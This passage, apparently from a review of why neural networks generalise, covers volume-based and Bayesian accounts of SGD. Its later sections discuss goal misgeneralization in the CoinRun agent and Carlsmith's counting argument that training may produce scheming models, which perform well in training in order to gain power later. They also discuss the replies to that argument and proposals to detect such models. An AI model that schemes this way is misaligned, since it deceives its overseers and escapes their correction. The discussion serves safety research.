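Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested this assumption in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). They trained a network with two hidden layers a million times to tell even digits from odd ones, each time on the same 10,000 examples, and stopped once it made no training errors. They recorded how each trained network labelled 100 test images, which can be labelled in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, ways. For comparison, they drew a million labellings from a Gaussian process, which gives the Bayesian predictions of an infinitely wide network.

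The average test error was 1.88 per cent for SGD and 1.61 per cent for the Gaussian process. The same few tens of labellings made up 90 per cent of the probability under both methods, and the probabilities that the two methods gave a labelling were typically within a factor of ten of each other. Other optimisers, convolutional networks and a text classifier for film reviews gave similar results. Mingard and colleagues concluded that networks generalise mainly because of their bias before training, and that SGD makes a smaller difference.

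The agreement is less striking than the figure of 10³⁰ makes it seem. Each method mislabels fewer than two of the 100 images on average, so nearly all its labellings are the correct one with a few changes. Mingard and colleagues found that mistakes on different images were nearly independent, so two accurate methods will assign similar probabilities to whole labellings if they tend to mislabel the same images. The test can still detect some differences. A formula for gradient descent with tiny steps on an infinitely wide network had an average error of 1.69 per cent, but the labellings it produced accounted for only 65.8 per cent of SGD's probability.

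The Gaussian process is also only an approximation to the posterior of a finite network. Wenzel and colleagues sampled such posteriors directly and found a larger gap between the posterior and SGD, though data augmentation caused much of it.

### Guess-and-check on a few examples

Guess-and-check needs no approximation. The networks it accepts are exact random draws from the solutions, and the fraction of guesses it accepts estimates the solutions' prior volume. It needs so many guesses that it is practical only for small datasets. For yes-or-no labels, a function chosen at random fits 32 examples about once in four billion attempts.

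Chiang and colleagues had reported that guessed networks generalise about as well as those trained with SGD. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced this result to the starting weights. They used 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7 and produced 2,000 networks with each method:

| Method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guess-and-check | 82.8% |
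| SGD, starting weights uniform between −1 and 1 | 83.6% |
| SGD, smaller standard starting weights | 96.3% |

Chiang and colleagues had used the large starting weights. These produce large outputs, so the loss is already tiny when the network first classifies every example correctly. The gradients are then too small to improve the network further. The scale of the weights does not affect guess-and-check, because multiplying the weights of a ReLU layer by a positive number does not change which class the network chooses.

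Peleg and Hein also started SGD from guessed networks that already fitted the data, and nearly all of them improved. SGD therefore moves from typical solutions towards better, rarer ones. But typical solutions were already far more accurate than chance (50 per cent), so the architecture accounts for much of the accuracy even with 16 examples.

Making the networks wider improved SGD's results but not those of guess-and-check, and the fraction of weight settings that fitted the data stayed the same. Valle Pérez and colleagues had predicted that the probability of a function would depend little on the number of weights once the network could compute every function. Adding layers made solutions rarer and guessed networks less accurate, while SGD's results stayed the same or got worse. Peleg and Hein therefore attribute the benefit of width to SGD, and the harm from depth on such small datasets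 to the architecture.

### Wang–Landau sampling step by step

Larger datasets require another method. With 600 examples in ten classes, labels chosen at random are all correct once in 10⁶⁰⁰ attempts. The Wang–Landau walk, which also measures the density of states, can still reach such rare weight settings. Pakman and colleagues used it to estimate g(A, Q), the number of binary weight settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q:

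1. Set log g to zero for every pair (A, Q), set the increment to 1, and start a count of visits to each pair.
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights, between three and nine in these experiments, and compute the new accuracies A′ and Q′.
3. Accept the change with probability g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′), or always if this ratio exceeds 1.
4. Add the increment to log g for the current pair and add one to its count, whether or not the weights changed.
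5. When every pair has at least about 80 per cent of the average number of visits, reset the counts, halve the increment and continue from step 2. Stop when the increment is very small, here 2⁻¹⁷.

Suppose one pair has a million times as many weight settings as its neighbour. At first the walk visits the first pair far more often, so that pair's log g rises faster. Once the difference in log g reaches log(10⁶), or 13.8, the walk accepts only one in a million proposed moves from the neighbour to the first pair, which cancels the difference in the number of settings.

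The result gives g only up to a constant factor. Mele and colleagues fix the factor by covering all accuracies and requiring the counts to add up to 2^N. Pakman and colleagues need only the value of Q at which g is largest among networks that classify every training example correctly, because nearly all of these networks have a test accuracy close to that value. The test images affect which networks the walk visits, but the final estimate corrects for this.

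To save time, several walkers covered overlapping ranges of accuracy and periodically exchanged weight settings. The longest run still took 645 hours. The walkers covered only settings with at most five training errors and test accuracy within a range of about ten percentage points. The researchers chose this range from trial runs, so the walkers could have missed a higher peak elsewhere. The visit counts can also even out before the walk has found every group of solutions, especially with binary weights, because solutions can be isolated from each other.

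### Typical solutions that beat trained networks

When this kind of sampling has been applied to networks with continuous weights, typical solutions have generalised better than trained ones. Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, studied 40 points of two colours arranged in a spiral. The networks had three or four hidden layers of six or eight neurons, and every weight was confined to a fixed range to keep the total volume finite. At the same training loss, typical weight settings classified 83 to 87 per cent of test points correctly, compared with 71 to 78 per cent for networks trained with Adam.

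Yang, Zhang and colleagues extended this to larger networks in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (2025). They replaced the random flips with simulated molecular motion, which uses the gradient to move all the weights at once. The table compares the test performance of typical weight settings with that of trained networks at the same low training loss.

| Task | Training examples | Weights | Typical settings |
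|---|---|---|---|
| Spiral in two colours | 40 | 116 or more | Better |
| Handwritten digits | 250 | 362 | Better |
| House prices | 730 | 6,661 | Better |
| Polymer band gaps | about 449 | 38,501 | Equal or slightly better |
| Photographs of deer and frogs | 2,500 | 43,604 | Better |
| Spiral with continuous labels, width 30 | 250 | 1,051 | Better |
| The same, width 1,000 | 250 | 1,005,001 | About equal |

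On the digits, at a training loss of 0.04, typical settings reached a test accuracy of about 76 per cent, while SGD reached 68 per cent. Yang and colleagues checked this with an ordinary simulation at low temperature. Its test accuracy rose slowly towards 76 per cent, even between moments with almost the same training loss.

The advantage disappeared in the network with a million weights. On the other tasks with networks of different widths, the advantage was also largest in the narrowest ones. Part of the result may therefore reflect how badly SGD trains very narrow networks, rather than how well typical solutions generalise.

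### Whether the amount of data resolves the conflict

Pakman and colleagues noted that Peleg and Hein had used at most 32 examples, while Yang and colleagues had mostly used far more. They suggested that the gap in test accuracy between typical and trained solutions closes as the dataset grows, and tested this with 30, 300 and 600 examples. The table gives the test accuracy in per cent for the simplest of their three architectures, which has about 76,000 binary weights. Gradient descent used all the examples at every step, and SGD used small batches.

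| Images | Examples | Typical solution | Gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 55.9 |
| Digits | 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 78.3 |
| Digits | 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 81.7 |
| Clothing | 30 | 31.7 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| Clothing | 300 | 62.1 | 76.5 | 69.4 |
| Clothing | 600 | 67.3 | 76.4 | 75.7 |

With more data, the gap in test accuracy between typical solutions and gradient descent on the digits fell from 30.2 to 13.5 percentage points. The peak in g also became narrower, so the solutions differed less in test accuracy. But with 600 examples, typical solutions were still 5.4 to 13.5 points behind across all the architectures and both training methods.

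If the network can compute the true function, the gap must eventually narrow, because the bound for guess-and-check forces the error of a typical solution towards zero as n grows. The ratio of the errors is a stricter measure. On the digits, a typical solution made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 examples and 2.2 times as many with 600. On the clothing images, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4, so by this measure typical solutions were catching up only on that dataset.

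The amount of data also does not explain why typical solutions did better on the spiral with only 40 examples. Width may be part of the answer. Peleg and Hein found that SGD improves with width while guessed networks do not, and Yang and colleagues found that the advantage of typical solutions shrank with width. SGD may therefore generalise worse than typical solutions in narrow networks and better in wide ones. The binary networks fit this pattern less clearly, because their typical solutions usually improved with width too.

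Binary weights make the comparison harder to extend to ordinary networks. Gradient descent cannot change a binary weight in small steps, so Pakman and colleagues trained continuous weights and used only their signs to compute the outputs. A network that computes its outputs from the continuous weights themselves might show a larger or smaller gap.

### The volume around one network

These methods measure the total volume of solutions at each test accuracy, which is feasible only for small networks. Scherlis and Belrose instead estimate the volume around a single trained network. They include all the weight settings that can be reached from it in a straight line before its predictions change by more than a set amount, usually an average divergence of 0.01 on held-out data. The estimate takes three steps:

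1. Choose a random direction in weight space.
2. Search for the distance r at which the change in the predictions reaches the limit.
3. Average r^N over many directions and multiply by the volume of an N-dimensional ball of radius 1. With a Gaussian prior, an integral of the prior density along each line replaces r^N.

For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, they estimate that a random draw from its starting distribution has a one in 10^(3.6 × 10⁸) chance of landing in this neighbourhood. The negative base-2 logarithm of that probability is 1.2 billion bits, or about 39 per weight.

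The estimate is almost certainly a lower bound on the volume, so 39 bits per weight is an upper limit on the description length. This limit is weak, because storing each weight as an ordinary 32-bit number takes less space. Either the true volume is far larger than the estimate, or the trained weights lie where the starting distribution has very low density. If the true function in the guess-and-check bound had a prior volume this small, the bound would be vacuous for any dataset with fewer than 830 million examples.

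The estimate is too low because a few steep directions shorten almost every random line. Suppose the neighbourhood is an ellipsoid in which half the axes have length 1 and half have length 0.1. It has the same volume as a ball of radius 0.32, the geometric mean of the axes, but a random line almost always leaves it at a distance of about 0.14. With 1,000 weights, a typical sample underestimates the volume by a factor of about 10³⁵⁰. The average over all directions is correct, but it depends on extremely long lines in directions too rare to sample. Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by sampling flat directions more often. The chance of overestimating the volume by a factor of k is at most 1/k, so when two versions of the method disagree, the larger estimate is almost certainly closer.

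The same weakness limits what we can infer about curvature from the estimates. For Pythia, the estimated volume grew roughly in proportion to the limit on the divergence raised to the power N/2, as in a regular model. But random lines almost always have steep components, so r would grow as the square root of the limit even if many directions were completely flat.

Scherlis and Belrose also compared two versions of an image classifier with 3.4 million weights, one trained normally and one "poisoned" by rewarding it for mistakes on a separate set of images. The poisoned network generalised worse and ended with a smaller estimated volume, as the hypothesis predicts, although its volume had been larger for much of training. This is modest support, because both volumes are lower bounds and the comparison does not measure how many similar neighbourhoods there are.

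### Sharp minima that generalise

Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, applied a similar estimator to networks trained on extra correct examples. They trained digit classifiers on 60 to 60,000 images, then measured the volume around each network using only the training loss on the 60 images. The networks trained on just those 60 had the largest volumes and the lowest test accuracy, about 67 per cent. Those trained on all 60,000 had far smaller volumes and were about 98 per cent accurate.

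Sharp minima that generalise very well therefore exist even for the smallest dataset, but training on that dataset never found them. This fits the claim that SGD tends to find solutions with large volumes, but contradicts the claim that the solutions with the largest volumes generalise best. It also suggests why more data helps. Additional examples shrink the volume around almost every solution, but they shrink it most around poor solutions, so the better solutions end up with the largest volumes. In the main digit experiment, the longest distance to the edge fell roughly as n^(−0.18), so ten times as much data divides the estimated volume by more than 10¹⁸⁰ for every thousand weights.

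The result compares networks trained on different amounts of data, so it does not settle the wider debate about flatness. When Fan and colleagues kept the dataset fixed and changed the batch size or used sharpness-aware minimisation, the flatter solutions generalised better.

On a spiral task and on modular arithmetic, training sometimes found smaller volumes than those around networks trained on more data. Fan and colleagues suggest that many small minima may have more total volume than a few large ones. Because this is possible, measuring individual minima cannot refute the hypothesis. During grokking, the volume around their network shrank steadily as its test accuracy rose, whereas the study that compared grokking to glass found more total volume at high test accuracy. These results can both be right if generalising solutions are numerous but individually small in volume.

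### Does volume only restate simplicity bias?

Pakman and colleagues regard the volume hypothesis as a consequence of simplicity bias, not a separate explanation. Whether a solution generalises depends on the correct labels of inputs outside the training set. Suppose we keep the network and the training set but change the correct labels of all other inputs. Every set of solutions keeps the same volume, but the solutions that used to generalise no longer do. The loss landscape alone therefore cannot make good solutions common, because the true function must also be one that the architecture favours.

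This is a sound objection to volume as a complete explanation, which also needs the claim that real tasks have simple rules. But simplicity is harder to define than volume. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program in general. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that several substitutes for it correlate with a function's probability but differ from one another, and they leave open which best captures the regularities of real data. The bound for guess-and-check needs only the prior volume p, and simplicity is a proposed reason why p is large for real tasks.

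Experiments can test the hypothesis by comparing typical solutions with trained networks. In the experiments of Peleg and Hein and of Pakman and colleagues, the two did not always match. Simplicity bias cannot explain that gap any better than volume can, because both are properties of the network before training.

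## Counting arguments about behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

In the experiments on the volume hypothesis, the test images came from the same source as the training images. A network in use also meets kinds of input that were missing from its training data, and the free energy is a weaker guide to its behaviour on those. If two weight settings give the same outputs on the training examples, they have the same energy, so their probabilities under the Gibbs distribution differ only through their prior densities, however differently they behave on other inputs. If the two settings also agree on everything the training source produces, fresh test examples from that source can't distinguish them either.

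### An agent that moved right

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on the video game CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. The training levels varied, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent still crossed the levels competently, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the right-hand end. Moving right and reaching the coin had earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward did not distinguish between them.

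An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it often. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels where it was placed at random, while a baseline agent collected it in 55.50 per cent. The paper suggests that the small difference may come from avoiding monsters and lava better.

Langosco and colleagues found that the agent pursued the coin far more reliably when the coin was placed randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20 per cent of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. In mazes, however, an agent trained to find cheese in the top right corner kept heading for the corner even after the researchers began to vary the cheese's position within a small region around it.

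Sometimes the training data do not show which rule is intended. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line, which it could identify by either colour or shape. When they then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials.

### The counting argument for scheming

Some researchers fear a more serious version of this failure, called scheming. A scheming model performs well in training to gain power later, so that it can pursue goals beyond the training task. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) gives an argument for expecting scheming, which he credits to Evan Hubinger and Mark Xu.

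Suppose training rewards a model for collecting gold coins. A model that doesn't scheme needs a fairly specific goal to do well, such as collecting gold coins or getting reward. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, such as maximizing paperclips or staples, and each of these goals would give it the same strategic reason to collect coins in training. More goals therefore lead to high reward with scheming than without it, so, other things being equal, training should produce a schemer. The argument assumes that the model understands its situation and that scheming is a good strategy for most long-term goals. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives the general pattern: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, a draw from it will probably be an X unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y.

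Carlsmith has reservations about this "strict" version because it assumes every individual model is equally likely. If a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, we still can't infer where Bob ate without knowing which food he prefers. SGD might likewise be biased toward one whole class of models. He gives more weight to a "hazy" version, in which the many routes to scheming are a reason to take the possibility seriously until someone explains why training would avoid it. He also notes that the space of goals may be infinite, in which case the argument needs a measure instead of a count.

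Training may overcome even a huge imbalance in the counts. In his example, there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal, but if each gradient step can halve the set of candidates, 100 steps cancel the imbalance. A large training run may have over a million steps. This works only if schemers differ from other models in something that affects training, such as the computation they use for planning. If both kinds of model have the same loss, any preference between them must come from the prior or from the dynamics of SGD.

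### The reply from overfitting

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never generalise. Their example is a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,096,561 functions fit the training data. A function drawn uniformly from these gets each remaining problem right with probability 1/19,999, so its test accuracy is typically 0.005 per cent. Yet the trained network generalised. Networks can also represent functions that generalise badly. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained some that had almost perfect training accuracy but did no better than chance on a test set.

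Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that outcomes get equal probability when we know of no reason to favour any of them. The resulting probabilities depend on how one divides up the outcomes. Dividing them into "schemes" and "does not scheme", for instance, gives scheming a probability of 50 per cent. They also doubt that a network has a separate slot for a goal, which training could fill from a long list of possible goals. In their view, a goal is a summary of behaviour, so behaviour is what we should predict. They put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent.

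Hubinger replied that he had not meant to count functions. A simple function corresponds to more weight settings than a complex one, so a count of weight settings can predict generalisation. Steven Byrnes added that counting and simplicity are two views of the same thing, because a short specification leaves more of the remaining bits free to vary. He also argued that anyone discussing very capable AI has already assumed a model that can plan and deceive, so the rarity of those abilities among random networks is no reassurance. He accepted that deception takes extra computation, which makes it somewhat less likely.

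The addition example refutes arguments that count every function equally. It is much weaker evidence about scheming, because a schemer would also answer ordinary test questions correctly and behave differently only when it had an opportunity. Hubinger's correction repairs the form of the counting argument, but nobody has measured how much volume schemers occupy in the weight space of any large model.

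The coin agent is evidence against the broader claim that training rarely produces the intended rule because so many other rules fit the training data. A later reviewer of Belrose and Pope's essay pointed out that the agent learned to go to the coin when trained on ordinary levels mixed with a few where the coin had been moved, even though astronomically many strange rules would also fit those levels.

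### One network, several counts

The choice of what to count can change the answer completely, even in a network with eleven weights. Suppose the network has to decide whether to move left or right. One weight, b, acts on a constant input of 1. The other ten, v₁ to v₁₀, correspond to ten unusual positions for the coin, all to the agent's left. When the coin is at position j, input j is 0.1 and the other position inputs are zero, so the agent moves right if

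b + 0.1vⱼ > 0.

In training, the coin is always at the right-hand end and all ten position inputs are zero, so any network with b > 0 fits the data. These networks can produce every combination of left and right on the ten unusual positions, giving 2¹⁰ = 1,024 functions. One of them always moves right, and another always goes to the coin.

If every weight has a standard Gaussian prior, b is usually much larger than 0.1vⱼ, so most networks that fit the data move right in all ten positions.

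| What one counts | Always moves right | Always goes to the coin |
|---|---|---|
| The two goals | 50% | 50% |
| The 1,024 functions | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Weight volume | 88% | 0.0009% |
| Results of long gradient descent | 100% | 0% |

The function that always moves right and the ten that make a single exception hold 92 per cent of the volume, although they are only 11 of the 1,024 functions. The last row assumes a logistic loss, which always pushes b upwards. The position weights never change, because their inputs are zero throughout training, so b eventually outweighs them all. If training stopped as soon as the model fitted the data, b could still be small enough for the random position weights to matter.

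Concentrated volume makes behaviour on unfamiliar inputs more predictable here, but the predicted behaviour is wrong. A different encoding can make it correct. Suppose a single input replaces the ten and gives the coin's direction as +s for right or −s for left. Only two functions then fit the training data. The one that follows the coin occupies a fraction (2/π) arctan s of the weight volume, which is 6 per cent at s = 0.1 and 94 per cent at s = 10. Long gradient descent gives the coin-following function when s is above 1 and the other function when s is below 1.

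The odds that training produces one kind of network rather than another depend on the volume of parameter space each kind occupies and on how strongly training favours each kind per unit of volume, neither of which can be determined by counting goals.

Small differences between models can matter a great deal under such a measure. Carlsmith estimates how many parameters a schemer could save by having a simpler goal. If a model with a trillion parameters uses 1 per cent of them for 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes at most a million parameters, or a millionth of the model, which is negligible as storage. But in a Bayesian posterior, even ten fewer constrained weights would lower the learning coefficient by about 5. At equal loss, this multiplies the simpler model's odds by about n⁵, where n is the number of training examples, or 10³⁰ for a million examples. Carlsmith's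 other objection to the simplicity argument does not depend on the measure. A capable model needs the concept of honesty anyway to understand the world, so adopting it as a goal may require little more than a pointer to it.

### The safety case for singular learning theory

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat* that singular learning theory could help replace such guesses with calculation. Developers mostly shape a model's behaviour through data, by fine-tuning it on chosen examples or human ratings. The data affect the model's internal mechanisms only indirectly, and models with equal training loss can contain different mechanisms.

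Their main example applies the crossing formula for free energies to a simple misaligned solution and a complex aligned one. Suppose the misaligned solution's loss is 0.001 higher per example and its learning coefficient is 100 lower. If the other terms cancel, the posterior puts more weight on the misaligned solution until n/log n reaches 100,000, at about 1.4 million examples. A dataset that perfectly specifies the right behaviour can therefore be too small to produce it.

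If the two losses are exactly equal, as when every coin was at the right-hand end, more data of the same kind only strengthens the preference for the simpler solution. Moving a few coins creates a difference in loss, which outweighs the difference in complexity once n is large enough. The theory offers a reason why a small amount of varied data can matter so much, but it describes the posterior rather than the algorithm that trained the agent.

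Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge this gap. As evidence that SGD can behave similarly, they cite transformers that learned linear regression from examples in their input. During training, these transformers first approached a general solution with a lower estimated learning coefficient, then moved to one that memorised the training tasks and had a higher coefficient.

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, tried to use the coefficient to control which mechanism a network learns. Their transformers classified strings of brackets as correctly nested or not. The training data left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. A network could therefore get every training example right by checking the nesting or by comparing the two totals. Testing it on the omitted strings shows which method it uses, because a network that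 only compares totals gets them all wrong.

They estimated how each training example affected the learning coefficient of both kinds of network, then made two new datasets and trained 100 networks on each version:

| Training data | Measured effect on the coefficient | Mean accuracy on omitted strings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | | 0.310 |
| Extra "almost nested" strings | Rose for nesting networks, barely changed for counting ones | 0.004 |
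| Extra "almost equal" strings | Fell for both, most for nesting networks | 0.497 |

Both rules give the same answers on all the added strings, so the new data did not simply teach the networks the right rule. Each shift went in the direction that the change in coefficients implies. However, Wang and Murfet had designed the "almost equal" strings to raise the coefficient of counting networks, so in that case they got the shift they intended, but not in the way they had planned.

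Training on the original data also produced both kinds of network. With 10,000 examples, a difference of only 5 between their coefficients would give posterior odds of about 10²⁰ to 1, so practically every run should have ended with the same rule. Either the two free energies were almost equal or SGD did not sample the posterior. The coefficient may therefore predict which mechanism a change in data will favour, but not how often each mechanism appears.

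Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics and Machine Learning Theory*, warns that parameters in a singular model have no unique role, so inspecting the weights cannot establish whether the model has learned what its designer intended. Volume might at least give a warning. Scherlis and Belrose could tell their poisoned image classifier from the normal one by its smaller volume, even on training images where the two behaved indistinguishably. They hope such estimates will eventually help detect scheming. But a small volume indicates complexity, which need not be harmful, and a simple shortcut could have a large volume.

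Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues consider the objection that trial and error may be enough to align future models. They answer that engineers built early steam engines without much theory, but needed thermodynamics once higher pressures began to cause fatal accidents. The comparison supports the view that some theory of generalisation is needed, but it doesn't show whether singular learning theory is the right one.

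Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, cautions that the theory does not guarantee that the selected solution is the intended one. The simplest solution may be a shortcut that fails on new kinds of input. He proposes a one-dimensional version of the coin game as a test for a better theory. A two-layer network learns to imitate perfect play, with the coin placed at random in a small fraction of episodes, and the task is to calculate how often training produces the shortcut. For linear policies, a theorem shows that this depends on how the input is encoded and not on the starting weights. For networks of finite width, the problem was open as of September 2026, even with two hidden neurons and a coin that never moves.
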